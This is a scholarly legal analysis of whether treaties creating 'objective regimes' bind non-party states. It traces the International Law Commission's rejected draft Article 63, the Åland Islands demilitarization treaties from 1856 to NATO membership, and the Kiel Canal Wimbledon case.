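According to the International Law Commission's *Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance* (1964), Alfred Verdross, an Austrian member, defended the article as in no way revolutionary because it rested entirely on consent. It also dealt with real cases, such as the Antarctic Treaty, in which a group of states had created a demilitarized regime that would in principle hold for all states if they did not protest.

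Verdross was also glad that Waldock had avoided the theory of rights *in rem*, which are rights in a thing that hold against everyone. De Luna explained that a cession of territory takes effect against outsiders automatically, whatever they or the parties want, while Waldock's regimes depended on what the parties intended and whether outsiders accepted.

But José María Ruda of Argentina concluded that the Commission could drop Article 63. He said Waldock could have explained objective regimes by custom, or by treating the treaties as semi-legislative, as McNair did, though Ruda thought the international community was not developed enough for that. Waldock had relied on consent instead, which draft Article 62 already covered. Mustafa Kamil Yasseen of Iraq agreed that a collateral agreement was the best way to extend a treaty to outsiders.

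Ruda's argument leaves out what was new in the draft, the rule about silence. Yasseen called that rule artificial and said it would present outsiders with a fait accompli. The article could be both redundant and dangerous because the two complaints concern different parts of it. Article 62 was enough for the part that relied on real consent, and most members did not want to go further than that.

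Jiménez de Aréchaga made the fullest case against the rule about silence. He argued that every foreign ministry would have to study every treaty between other states, work out whether it might create an objective regime, and protest formally if it disagreed, which would be an unfriendly gesture. A ministry that missed a treaty might find its state bound. He was sure that governments preferred the existing position, in which other states' treaties had no legal consequences for them and they could wait to take a view until they needed one. Abdul Hakim Tabibi of Afghanistan added that some governments' officials already had trouble keeping up with the mass of documents from international organizations. Ángel Paredes of Ecuador said that a state might be silent because it did not know what the others had agreed.

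Rosenne supported the article but found a practical fault in the same clause. Up to twelve months could pass between a treaty's registration and its publication by the United Nations, and registration alone did not entitle other states to study the text. The period for protest could therefore run for a year before an outside state was able to read the treaty.

De Luna was milder, disliking the use of silence as consent but not considering this a fundamental objection. He said many treaties concluded within the UN's specialized agencies already used it. He also mentioned domestic rules that give legal effect to an administration's silence, which are meant to protect citizens from official delay but often turn out to be a trap. The comparison with the agencies does not help Waldock much, because a state that joins an agency's treaty, unlike an outsider, has agreed to the rule about silence.

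These objections are strong against a fixed deadline but weaker against acquiescence in general, which depends on whether a state would have been expected to protest. Waldock's clause had no such condition, so it would have bound a landlocked country on another continent on the same day as A.

### Who would be making the law?

Jiménez de Aréchaga's other main objection was that the rule about silence and the rule that accepting states were bound would together let groups of states legislate for the rest of the world. He expected the great powers to do most of the legislating. He observed that nearly all the examples of "international settlements" in McNair and in the French lawyer Charles Rousseau came from the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century system in which the leading European powers managed the continent's affairs together. He allowed for exceptions where the parties represented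 the great majority of the international community, as when states drew up the UN Charter.

Yasseen said the theory that powerful states act as a de facto international government might explain why a regime had become binding in practice, but did not justify it.

Radhabinod Pal of India thought the membership of the international community had changed too much for the old practice to be a guide. It had once consisted of a few European powers, but since then the peoples of Asia and Africa had won independence and the United Nations had been founded. Tabibi said his region knew from experience what such regimes meant, because outside states had sometimes used them to secure wider rights than those of the states with real territorial competence.

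Waldock thought that some of this was exaggerated and that his colleagues were too influenced by memories of the Concert of Europe. He had a fair point about the text, since his draft required the territorial state's agreement and left every other state free to protest. That freedom is less useful to a new state with a small foreign ministry, and no use to one that becomes independent after the deadline. The Italian member Roberto Ago had said he wanted to speak about new states. Waldock expected no trouble over their rights, but he admitted there might be a problem if others tried to hold a new state to duties, such as the protection of minorities.

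De Luna approved of the principle but feared that governments would see Article 63 as an endorsement of rule by the great powers. He did not want the treaty draft to fail as the Commission's earlier project on arbitration had. He said he would accept the article only if the Commission adopted it unanimously or by a very large majority.

Taslim Elias of Nigeria proposed deleting the article. Abdullah El-Erian of Egypt supported the proposal, arguing that the problem was too closely tied to other parts of international law for a set of rules on treaties to settle. He preferred a passage in the commentary drawing attention to some of the "objective effects" of treaties and explaining the difficulty. With that passage, he thought, the draft article on custom might be all the Commission needed.

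El-Erian also reserved his position on any distinction between the Suez Canal and other canals between oceans. Waldock replied that he had never meant to draw one, and that it was perhaps unfortunate that some treaties of this type concerned politically controversial canals. Rosenne reserved his position on canals too. Egypt was then barring Israeli ships from Suez, so an article codifying canal regimes would have drawn the Commission into an ongoing dispute.

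### The case for keeping it

Rosenne was the most wholehearted supporter of Article 63. He said well-established practice proved that states could already create a state of affairs valid erga omnes by treaty, and that this was necessary in international life. He did not think the consent article already covered such cases, because it dealt with particular states or classes of states, while Article 63 applied to any state with an interest in the subject. He also did not think objective regimes were a matter of custom. He compared the system to a parliament, where a qualified majority makes law for the minority and people do not usually see this as one side imposing its will. But a parliament gets its authority from a constitution, and the critics complained that nothing comparable gives a group of states authority over the others.

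Some members supported the idea of objective regimes but disliked Waldock's text. Herbert Briggs of the United States, who was in the chair but spoke as a member, said that objective regimes undoubtedly existed. He attributed them to custom, which forms slowly, and credited Waldock with trying to speed it up. He suggested a short, general article under which a state outside the treaty would be bound if it accepted the regime expressly or by its conduct.

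Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia rejected the draft as a relic of great-power practice, but he asked Waldock to mention a case in which a regime did bind states that had no part in making it. His example was the navigation regime for the Danube, which the river states had set up in the Belgrade Convention of 1948. He reasoned that states along a river have the competence to regulate it, so other states had to submit to the regime. This argument is close to the idea of attributed competence that Klein put forward sixteen years later, and unlike Waldock's article, it makes no allowance for protest.

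Waldock acknowledged that if Article 63 were deleted, a revised Article 62 could cover rights of passage through territory, rivers and sea routes, but not demilitarization or neutralization. He had written Article 63 mainly with treaties about peace in mind. The difference makes sense because a state accepts a right of passage when its ships use it, but staying away from a demilitarized island doesn't show acceptance. Custom could eventually fill the gap, but Article 63 was meant to bring a treaty into the general legal order without that wait. Waldock thought it would be unacceptable, for instance, for an outside state to claim that Antarctica was *res nullius*, belonging to nobody.

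The Chinese member, Liu Chieh, agreed with Waldock that Article 63 had a subject of its own, but wanted it deleted because it dealt with separate, politically charged situations. Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan asked for a new draft, and Tunkin replied that this would be illogical when the very large majority wanted no article at all. By the end of the meeting on 5 June, about a dozen members had called for deletion or endorsed the arguments for it. Waldock acknowledged that the majority was against him and said that perhaps demilitarization and neutralization could be left to state practice and custom.

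Two years later, Waldock's *Sixth Report on the Law of Treaties* (1966) reviewed a list of articles. Five of them concerned states not party to a treaty, and none mentioned objective regimes. By then, Article 63 covered treaties that conflict with each other.

### What the Commission said in 1966

The International Law Commission explained the omission in one paragraph of its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966). Some members believed that treaties creating objective regimes existed as a concept in international law and deserved separate treatment. Others accepted that treaty rights and duties may come to be valid erga omnes (towards all states), but did not attribute this to a special institution of treaty law. They attributed it either to the rule on rights for states outside a treaty, now Article 36 of the Convention, or to a custom "grafted" onto the treaty.

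The Commission decided to "leave this question aside" because a rule recognizing that treaties could directly create objective regimes might be unlikely to win general acceptance. It added that the article on rights, together with custom, gave a legal basis for treaty rights and obligations valid erga omnes, and that this went "as far as is at present possible".

The article on rights does not help with a plain prohibition, such as a ban on naval stations. For that kind of rule the Commission pointed only to custom, and it said that the duty then comes from custom, not from the treaty. Its examples included the neutralization of Switzerland, so it did think that custom could form around a regime for a particular place. But if five states demilitarized an island group today, the commentary would give them no basis for holding other states to the ban until state practice had made it custom.

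The conference that met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to turn the draft into a convention did not restore the article. Its changes to the articles on outsiders tended to make it harder to bind them. Delegates required that an outsider's acceptance of a duty be *in writing*, and they added the words "recognized as such" to the Commission's article on custom.

### Rejected, or left to general law?

The history gives some support to Schweisfurth's view that the drafters rejected the category. They considered the supposed exception and left it out, and the Commission's remark about going as far as possible suggests that it saw nothing to codify beyond consent and custom.

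On the other reading, the drafters only set the subject aside. Salerno takes this view in the chapter *Part III Observance and Application of Treaties, 14 Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*. He says that the Convention neglected the issue, and that under general international law such treaties may affect outsiders even when they do not embody customary rules, although outsiders never acquire the same status as parties. The wording of the 1966 commentary supports this reading. The Commission based its decision on a prediction of what governments would accept, not a finding that the doctrine was wrong, and the words "at present" leave room for change.

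The drafters also left out other subjects that certainly have rules of their own, and nobody infers from those omissions that the rules don't exist. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) had no provisions on state succession or on a state's responsibility for breaking a treaty, because the Commission meant to deal with both elsewhere. The Commission also declined to cover the whole relationship between treaties and custom, which it thought deserved an independent study.

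That comparison is imperfect because Article 73 of the Convention expressly reserves questions of succession and responsibility, while no article does the same for objective regimes. The articles on outsiders reserve only custom. The preamble leaves questions the Convention does not regulate to customary law, but Article 34 regulates this one. A lawyer who argues that a treaty *by itself* puts a duty on an outsider without its consent is contradicting Article 34, even though the drafters were reluctant to discuss objective regimes.

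So the second reading works only if the duty comes from somewhere other than the treaty. Some of the Commission's members thought it could, including Jiménez de Aréchaga, one of the article's firmest opponents. He accepted that states have a general duty not to disturb lawful situations that other states have created by treaty. He traced this duty to the principle of non-intervention, but thought it would go too far to turn it into a duty to obey all the general obligations in the treaty. The duty he accepted is close to Fitzmaurice's duty of respect, and deleting Article 63 did not abolish it.

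The debate is better evidence about A than about B. Members considered a rule that would have bound A merely because time had passed, and they refused to adopt it. The coastal states therefore cannot rely on the twenty years alone and have to prove acquiescence in the ordinary way. Waldock's draft would not have bound B, so when members in effect rejected it, they were not deciding whether a regime can bind a state that protests.

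Anyone who thinks general law contains such a rule has to prove it from what states and courts have done. Waldock still considered the subject open. When he turned to treaties about territory that has changed hands, in *Fifth Report on Succession in Respect of Treaties* (Waldock, 1972), he recalled telling the Commission that it would need to bear in mind its earlier discussion of objective regimes.

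## Why was Finland bound by an Åland treaty it had not signed?

Writers who believe in objective regimes often give the Åland Islands as their prime example. The archipelago lies between Finland and Sweden at the mouth of the Gulf of Bothnia and has more than 6,000 islands and skerries and about 31,000 people. Sweden ruled it until 1809, Russia until 1917, and Finland has ruled it since. Russia promised in 1856 to keep the islands unfortified, but Finland could not have joined in that promise because it did not become a state until 1917.

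### Russia's promise

When Sweden lost Finland and Åland to Russia in 1809, its negotiators asked Russia to promise that the islands would stay unfortified, but Russia refused. Russia later began building a fortress on the islands, at Bomarsund, which British and French forces destroyed in 1854 during the Crimean War. Britain and France then offered the islands to Sweden. According to the Åland government's handbook *Policy för Ålands demilitarisering och neutralisering* (2015), Sweden declined because it was neutral, but tried to get them at the peace congress two years later. At the congress, Russia refused to give up territory but accepted a ban on fortifying the islands.

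In a short convention with Britain and France on 30 March 1856, the Russian emperor promised that the Åland Islands would not be fortified and would have no military or naval establishment. Article 33 of the general peace treaty, signed the same day, gave the convention the same force as the treaty itself, which extended it to the treaty's other signatories, Austria, Prussia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. Sweden signed neither document and is not mentioned in either.

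From 1906 Russia sounded out other powers about ending the ban, without success. During the First World War it fortified the islands anyway, after assuring Sweden and its own allies that the fortifications would last only as long as the war.

Finland declared its independence on 6 December 1917. The Åland islanders, who speak Swedish, wanted to rejoin Sweden, and Sweden asked for a plebiscite. In July 1920, with the consent of both countries, the Council of the League of Nations asked a committee of three jurists whether the dispute was a purely domestic matter for Finland and what duties to demilitarize the islands still existed. The jurists, who took a month to answer, were Ferdinand Larnaude, dean of the Paris law faculty; Antonius Struycken, a Dutch councillor of state; and Max Huber, a Swiss government lawyer.

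The committee decided that the dispute was not purely domestic, because it had begun before Finland was fully established as a state. The Council could therefore deal with the dispute, and in June 1921 it awarded the islands to Finland. Lawyers still argue about the committee's answer to the other question.

### The Jurists' "objective law"

The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) first argues that the 1856 convention had survived the war. The convention's three parties had fought on the same side, so even a rule that war cancels treaties between enemies would not have ended it. The Jurists thought Russia's wartime forts had not ended it either. They found it hard to accept that one party can destroy a treaty by breaking it while the others do nothing, and Russia had said the forts were temporary.

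The convention was in force, but Finland had made no commitment under it, and no state had made one to Sweden. Sweden argued that the convention had created a servitude, which would bind any owner of the islands. The Jurists declined to endorse this argument, noting that states did not generally accept that international servitudes exist and that the 1910 tribunal in the Newfoundland fisheries case had contested the idea. They added that although Åland carried the burden, Swedish territory could hardly be the land that benefited, because the treaties did not mention Sweden.

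The Jurists concluded from the negotiations that the powers had meant to make "European law". They rejected the simpler reading that Russia had only made a promise to Britain and France, who could release Russia from it whenever they liked. In the peace preliminaries, the powers at war with Russia had reserved the right to add conditions "in a European interest", and their first condition was that Åland be left unfortified. The congress then attached the convention to the general treaty over Russia's objection, which gave a say to states that had not fought in the Baltic.

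They added that since 1815 the powers had often tried, especially in peace treaties, to create "true objective law, a real political status" with effects beyond the contracting parties. They contrasted this with "individual and subjective" obligations, which one particular state owes to another. An objective status, as they used the term, applies to a place no matter who owns it.

The Jurists therefore concluded that neither a single power nor a few signatories by agreement among themselves could abolish the settlement. They held that Finland was bound because a new state that asks for recognition must accept the international settlements that already apply to its territory. In their view, Sweden had no right under the convention, since it was not a party and the parties had not created a right for it. But it could insist on compliance as a directly interested power because of the settlement's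 "objective nature". Sweden's case was stronger because it had always claimed this and the signatories had never disputed it.

The Jurists also said that the ban on fortifications would survive if Sweden acquired the islands, although in private law a servitude disappears when one person comes to own both pieces of land. Sweden would have to obey the ban, and Finland would then have as strong an interest in it as Sweden had before. The ban's purpose was to prevent whichever country held the archipelago from gaining too much influence.

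This part of the Jurists' report is the most useful for understanding what an objective regime might be, but it has two limits. Sweden's right lasted only until the parties to the 1856 settlement cancelled it, so Sweden could not have stopped them from ending the ban together. The Jurists also concluded that "every State interested" may insist on compliance, but that the duty to comply falls on "any State in possession" of the islands. They did not say that a state with no territory there had any duties.

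The legal basis is also thin. The Jurists showed that the powers had wanted to bind other states as well as themselves, and described them as having "tried" to create objective law, but did not explain why trying was enough. A state that distrusted the Concert of Europe could accept all the report's historical findings and still ask why. Several members of the ILC raised the same question in 1964.

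### Did Finland simply inherit the promise?

Cahier thought the rules on state succession could explain Finland's position without any objective regime. The Finnish lawyer Tore Modeen is less definite. In *Völkerrechtliche Probleme der Aland-Inseln* (1977), he writes that those rules allow one to regard whoever held the islands as bound by the 1856 convention, while some lawyers preferred to explain the obligation by a servitude and the Jurists by European public law.

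One simple explanation is succession: Finland took over the islands from Russia, and with them the ban on fortifying them. This explanation requires a special rule for treaties about territory, because a state that broke away was usually thought to start free of its predecessor's treaties. Finland did not inherit Russia's alliances, for example.

States wrote such a rule down in 1978, in the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties. Under Article 11, a succession does not "as such" affect a boundary established by a treaty, or the treaty rights and duties relating to the boundary's regime. Article 12 extends this to other territorial regimes. It protects restrictions on the use of land that benefit a particular foreign territory, which are in effect servitudes. It also protects restrictions that benefit a group of states or all states, without requiring any particular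 territory to benefit, and so avoids the difficulty that the Jurists had with Sweden. In both cases the restriction must be "considered as attaching" to the territory.

Åland fits the second kind well. Article 12 does not cover a predecessor's agreement to host foreign military bases, so under it a new state can inherit a ban on bases but not a duty to accept them. The words "as such" limit both articles, so a change of sovereign does not by itself end the regime, but something else might.

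The 1978 convention covers only successions that occurred after it entered into force in 1996, so it does not apply to Finland's independence. Few states have joined it. For Åland, it matters only as evidence of customary law.

The ILC, which drafted the articles, took the view in its 1974 commentary that a new state succeeds to the situation the treaty has produced, not to the treaty itself. It thought, as it had in 1966, that regimes in the interest of many states arise from the carrying out of the treaty and from the custom that develops around it. On this view, Finland did not become a party to the 1856 convention in 1917, but acquired islands that were already subject to a ban on fortifications.

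The explanation by succession conflicts less with the Jurists' explanation than Cahier supposed. If Finland inherited the ban because it was attached to the islands, then a treaty and the practice under it can attach a ban to a place, which is a large part of what the Jurists said.

However, succession passes Russia's duty to Finland without adding Sweden to the states that can demand performance. Without the objective status that the Jurists attributed to the treaty, Sweden would have needed a promise of its own, and by 1920 it had part of one. In December 1918 Finland had agreed with Sweden and Germany on the demolition of the existing Russian forts, though that is not the same as agreeing never to build new ones. The Jurists cited this agreement as evidence that the interest in an unfortified Åland was permanent.

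#### The Danube dams

The International Court went further than the ILC in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams and a bypass canal on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of that year, and Slovakia took over its side of the project. Hungary argued, among other things, that the treaty could not have remained in force after Czechoslovakia ceased to exist.

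The judges held that Article 12 reflected customary law and that the 1977 treaty had created a territorial regime. The treaty attached rights and duties to a stretch of the Danube, and by moving the main shipping lane into the canal it affected other countries that used the river. Hungary could point out that Article 12 preserves rights and obligations and does not mention the treaty itself. The judges thought the drafters chose this wording because many treaties that had set up such regimes were no longer in force. If the treaty was still in force, it bound the new state, so the 1977 treaty itself bound Slovakia from its first day.

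Jan Klabbers, a Dutch lawyer at the University of Helsinki, criticized the Court's judgment in a 1998 article, "Cat on a Hot Tin Roof", in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*. He objected that the Court had given little support for its claim about custom and had almost erased the distinction between a treaty and the regime it creates.

A contract to build dams contains timetables, cost shares and technical duties, and most of these are not tied to a river in the way that a ban on forts is tied to an island. If the whole treaty passes to a new state because part of it is territorial, that state inherits much more than a burden on its land. It may also gain a say in changing the treaty, which a party normally has but a state that has inherited only a regime may not.

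The judgment is less helpful on objective regimes in general than it looks. Slovakia had taken over the territory that the treaty dealt with, so the judges did not have to decide whether the treaty imposed duties on Austria or Romania.

### Silence and a state's own territory

Eight years after the Åland report, Huber again considered how treaties affect states that are not parties to them, this time as sole arbitrator in the *Island of Palmas* case (1928). Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, in a treaty that drew a line around the ceded territory. The small island of Palmas lay inside the line, but the Netherlands had long exercised authority there. In 1899 the United States notified the Dutch government of the treaty, and the Dutch did not object.

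Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands. Spain could not transfer rights it did not have, and a sovereign does not lose territory merely because it stays silent about a treaty between others that seems to dispose of it. He accepted that silence can count, and part of the Dutch case was that nobody had protested during the long period in which the Netherlands openly acted as sovereign. Failure to protest a state's continued conduct on an island is much better evidence than failure to protest a document.

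The 1856 demilitarization of Åland was valid because Russia, which was sovereign over the islands, agreed to it. If Britain and France had adopted it by themselves and sent Russia a copy, Russia's failure to answer would not have bound it.

A tribunal might require less proof of consent from a distant state that stays silent about Åland, because that state loses only a possible use of another state's territory, not territory of its own. *Island of Palmas* does not rule out acquiescence in such a case, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring consent from an unanswered notification.

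### The 1921 convention and the state it left out

When the Council awarded Åland to Finland, it also asked for a new and broader treaty on the islands' military status. The resulting convention was signed in Geneva on 20 October 1921, but sources disagree about how many states signed it. Modeen lists nine, omitting France, while nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland's Demilitarization and Neutralization* lists nine, omitting Latvia. The official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Convention Respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1922), lists ten: Germany, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, the British Empire, Italy, Latvia, Poland and Sweden. Finland also treats Iceland as a party because it had the same king as Denmark in 1921.

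In Article 1 Finland undertook not to fortify the islands, "confirming, to the extent requisite", what Russia had declared in 1856. The phrase leaves open whether Finland had already been bound. Finland was now bound by its own signature, and Sweden had gained a treaty right.

The new convention also neutralized the islands. In wartime nobody may use them for military operations, though Finland may lay mines in their waters and fight off a sudden attack. In peacetime no country's armed forces may enter the zone, with a few exceptions such as short visits by one or two light Finnish warships. Foreign warships keep the right of innocent passage through the territorial waters. Article 8 keeps the convention in force whatever changes take place in the Baltic. Finland had asked the other states to delete that article, but they refused.

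In Article 9, the parties asked the League's Council to bring the convention to the attention of all League members, so that the islands' status might "be respected by all" as part of the actual rules of conduct among governments. Under the same article, another state can join only if every party agrees to invite it. According to Hannikainen (1994), in *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status of the Aland Islands*, the parties have never invited any state.

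Hannikainen, a Finnish lawyer, finds this combination surprising. The wording of Article 9 is at least as consistent with a hope that custom would form as with a belief that the treaty itself bound states that had not signed it. The parties requested respect, and states do not usually request what they believe others already have a duty to do.

The most important outsider was Soviet Russia, which had told the powers in 1919 and 1920 that they could not dispose of Åland without it. Other governments had not yet recognized the Soviet government, and the Jurists thought its absence should not hold up a settlement. They expected Russia to be free to join once it had a recognized government, but under Article 9 any of the ten parties could prevent that.

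Modeen reports that after the Soviet Union joined the League in 1934, it always maintained that the 1921 convention did not bind it. The Soviet Union was a real state that resembled Outsider B. It had a navy in the region and a strong interest in the islands, and it openly rejected the treaty. Its conduct over the next few years is therefore better evidence than other states' silence.

By 1939 Finland and Sweden no longer trusted the League to protect the islands. Their Stockholm Plan would have permanently removed the southernmost islands from the zone and let Finland take defensive measures in the rest for ten years, with Swedish help if it asked. The other parties to the convention agreed, though Britain and France set some conditions. The Soviet Union, which was not a party, blocked the plan in the League's Council. Sweden then withdrew its bill from parliament, and Finland did not want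 to go on alone.

The veto is weak evidence for the Jurists' 1920 view that Russia, as an interested state, could rely on the islands' status even after losing them. The Soviet Union had a seat on the Council and used its vote, and a state can vote against a plan even if the plan would not infringe any of its legal rights. The Soviet Union also wanted the islands to stay demilitarized while denying that the convention bound it.

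Later that year the Soviet Union attacked Finland. Finland fortified Åland and informed the parties to the convention, none of which objected. Modeen writes that the Soviet Union did not respect the islands' neutrality, though according to Hannikainen the fighting never reached them. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, an attack the Soviet Union had no right to make even without the convention. No court considered whether the Soviet Union had a separate duty to leave Åland out of its wars.

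After the Winter War, the Soviet Union made its own treaty with Finland rather than relying on an objective status. The agreement of 11 October 1940 required Finland to demilitarize the islands and not make them available to foreign forces. It also allowed the Soviet Union to open a consulate in Mariehamn, the capital of Åland, to supervise compliance. Finland refortified the islands in 1941, when it was fighting alongside Germany, and the 1944 armistice revived the 1940 agreement. Article 5 of the 1947 Paris peace treaty required the islands to remain demilitarized "in accordance with the situation as at present existing". In July 1992 Finland and Russia confirmed that the 1940 agreement was still in force.

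These treaties made demilitarization very secure, but neither the 1940 agreement nor the 1947 treaty mentions neutralization. Russia is therefore bound by treaty to accept an unfortified Åland but has never signed a promise to keep war away from it. Hannikainen cites an argument by Marja Lehto, another Finnish lawyer, that the Soviet Union accepted through its conduct that neutralization was binding. This is hard to reconcile with the position Modeen describes, unless the conduct came after the denials and was clear enough to outweigh them.

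### Has the regime become custom?

The government of Åland maintains in its handbook that both parts of the regime have become customary law for states that never signed, and that amending the treaties would not change this. The islanders have an obvious interest in this claim, but some evidence supports it. In a 2012 bill on shared airspace with Estonia, Latvia and Norway, the Finnish government treated demilitarization as custom and therefore saw no need to mention it in the agreement. A military exercise that breached the rules in 2003 led to an inquiry and a promise to respect them.

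Other practice suggests that a smaller group of states has a legal interest in Åland. In 1969, when Finland decided that the convention allowed military helicopters to land on the islands for rescue work, it notified the signatories. It did so again in 1984, when it adjusted the boundary with Sweden at the skerry of Märket. If every state had such an interest, one might expect Finland to have notified more of them.

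Hannikainen considers it safe to say that the regime is regional custom in the Baltic, and thinks it may be European custom. He is less sure that it is a "permanent settlement", his preferred term for an objective regime. It troubles him that Finland set the rules aside in both of its wars with the Soviet Union and that the other parties to the 1921 convention did not mind. He doubts that states would follow the convention to the letter in another crisis.

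Even the regional custom is difficult to test in the way the International Court required in 1969, because nearly every state on the Baltic is bound by a treaty. Hannikainen mentions one exception, Lithuania, which had no treaty obligations on Åland. A rule of Baltic custom would bind Lithuania anyway, but so far as the record shows, Lithuania has never wanted to do anything on the islands that the rule forbids.

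Spiliopoulou Åkermark (2025), in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies*, describes Åland's status as customary law and, to a large extent, an obligation erga omnes. The study is mainly about how Åland can enforce its autonomy, and does not specify exactly how far the customary and erga omnes obligations extend.

### Åland inside NATO

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. The two states that had worried most about each other's control of Åland are now allies, and the treaties mainly limit how they can prepare for a Russian attack.

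According to The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* (2026), the Finnish foreign ministry holds that NATO membership does not affect Åland's status and that Finland is prepared to defend the islands' neutrality. In December 2023, the ministry published a legal study, which the President had commissioned according to Ålands landskapsregering's *Utrikes- och säkerhetspolitiska redogörelsen* (2026). The study found no legally certain way to end or suspend the clause that gives Russia its consulate.

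A Finnish officer, Major Daniel Forsell, challenged the ministry in a thesis at the National Defence University in late 2025. According to The Northern Voices, he proposed that the signatories first end the 1856 and 1921 conventions by agreement, and that Finland then end the 1940 agreement on its own, citing changed circumstances, obsolescence and national security.

The Jurists' reasoning supports part of this plan, because they accepted that the parties to the 1856 settlement could replace it together. But they counted Russia as one of those parties, and a government in Moscow would probably not agree. Modeen's view is more useful to Forsell, because he thought the Soviet Union could not claim rights under the 1856 convention by succession, since the convention had given Russia only burdens. Even so, the 1947 peace treaty would remain, and the reported plan does not deal with it.

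The argument from changed circumstances is also difficult. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty on this ground only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the duties still to be performed. Hannikainen concluded in 1994 that Finland could not meet this standard, and that Article 8 of the 1921 convention made the argument harder still. Finland had used the argument successfully in 1990 to drop most of the military restrictions in the 1947 treaty, but it kept the article on Åland. Finland's membership of NATO and Russia's invasion of Ukraine are much larger changes than any Hannikainen had to consider. They make the old rules more dangerous for Finland, but they do not change what it has to do under them.

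The political case for keeping the regime depends little on these points. In *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, Peifer (2026) reports that some critics consider the restrictions strategically obsolete. He replies that fortifying Åland would add little to what Finland can already do, while breaking the treaties would give Russia a propaganda victory and damage the reputation small states need for keeping agreements. His military argument is disputable, since Finnish officers have warned for decades that an undefended Åland invites a surprise attack.

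So far the regime's supporters are winning. In a March 2026 poll cited by The Northern Voices, 73 percent of Ålanders wanted to keep demilitarization, although earlier polls had found most mainland Finns open to ending it. In June, *SDP står starkt bakom demilitariseringen* (2026), a letter in the local newspaper Ålandstidningen, declared the Finnish Social Democrats' firm support for the regime. The Finnish government has looked for security measures that would not change the treaties. Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026) reports that in November the government proposed changing the autonomy law to let the state take over property on the islands for security reasons.

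### What about a state with no link to the islands?

The United States is a good test because it has a powerful navy and a defence agreement with Finland but is not a party to any of the treaties of 1856, 1921, 1940 or 1947. It never joined the League of Nations, so it was not among the states that the parties hoped to reach through Article 9.

Finland would break its promises to the other parties to the 1921 convention and to Russia if it invited the United States to station troops in Mariehamn. Even if Finland had signed nothing after 1917, it would still be breaking an obligation, provided that the Jurists or the succession lawyers are right about the 1856 ban. The other parties could complain to Finland, but it is much less clear that they could also accuse the United States of breaking the law.

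The Jurists' report would not bind the United States, because it puts duties only on the state that holds the islands. Succession would not bind the United States either, because it has not succeeded to anything there, and Baltic or European custom would not do so without a further argument. Holger Rotkirch, a Finnish diplomat whom Hannikainen quotes, considered the regime part of customary law "binding on the international community as a whole". But the record contains hardly any occasion on which a state outside Europe wanted to come to the islands, so little practice supports this view.

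The 2024 defence agreement between Finland and the United States lists fifteen sites for American use, none of them on Åland, according to Northern Voices. Finland could not have offered a site there without breaking its own treaties, so the omission is evidence of what Finland thinks it owes. It would be evidence of an American duty only if the United States had wanted a site on Åland and had given the islands' status as its reason for not asking.

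## Do canal treaties bind outsiders or only give them rights?

Few states outside the Baltic have ever had an interest in Åland, but ships of almost every flag use the big canals, so there is far more practice by outsiders at canals than at demilitarized islands. But most of that practice consists of using a right. A state whose ship pays the toll and passes through has not shown that it thinks the treaty binds it in any other way.

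The Kiel Canal joins the North Sea to the Baltic across Germany, the Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea across Egypt, and the Panama Canal joins the Atlantic to the Pacific across Panama. Foreign ships have a right of passage through natural straits under general international law, but the owner of a canal can normally keep them out. An outsider that claims a right to use a canal therefore needs a treaty, or a rule that has grown out of one.

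### Kiel: the case of the *Wimbledon*

Germany built the Kiel Canal on its own territory and until 1919 decided for itself which foreign ships could use it. Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles then required Germany to keep the canal "free and open", on equal terms, to the merchant ships and warships of every country at peace with it. Other articles limited Germany's charges to the canal's costs and allowed it to apply reasonable police, customs and health rules.

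The main dispute over the canal arose from a war between Poland and Soviet Russia, which was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. Germany was a party, though an unwilling one.

On 21 March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The director of canal traffic turned it away. Germany was neutral in the war, and its neutrality orders of July 1920 banned the transit of arms to either side. The French ambassador asked Berlin to let the ship through, and Berlin refused. After eleven days the *Wimbledon* left to go through the Danish straits instead, which added two days to the voyage.

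Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany. In June 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice let Poland join them because Poland was also a party to the treaty. In August the Court ruled against Germany in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923).

The judges began with the text of Article 380, which made one exception, for nations not at peace with Germany. The drafters had evidently considered future wars, so the judges concluded that the lack of an exception for wars between other states was deliberate. The judges also compared the article with the treaty's clauses on Germany's other waterways, which opened those waterways only to the Allied and Associated Powers.

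Germany argued that the right of passage was a servitude, and that a court must interpret such a burden on sovereignty as narrowly as possible. The judges declined to decide whether servitudes exist in international law, which they called a very controversial question. Germany had accepted an important limit on its sovereignty whether it owed passage under a servitude or a contract. The judges agreed that a court should interpret such a limit narrowly in case of doubt, but not against the plain terms of the article.

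The choice between servitude and contract could have mattered a great deal to an outsider such as Norway, which had a large merchant fleet but had stayed out of the war and was not a party to the treaty. Norway could perhaps have enforced a servitude over the canal for the benefit of all nations, but if Germany had only made a contract, Norway would have had to show that the parties meant to give it a right. Article 386 let "any interested Power" go to court, and that phrase may be wide enough to include Norway. The judges had no reason to decide the point, because all five states on the winning side were parties to the treaty.

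Germany also argued that a state cannot give up its rights as a neutral in advance. The judges replied that making such a promise is itself an exercise of sovereignty. They noted that warships of countries at war, and merchant ships carrying contraband (war supplies for one side), had often passed through Suez without anyone accusing the Ottoman Empire of breaking its neutrality. The same was true of Panama before the United States entered the First World War. The judges took these cases to illustrate a general opinion that an artificial waterway between two open seas, once permanently "dedicated to the use of the whole world", becomes like a natural strait, and that its owner stays neutral even if it lets through a warship of a country at war.

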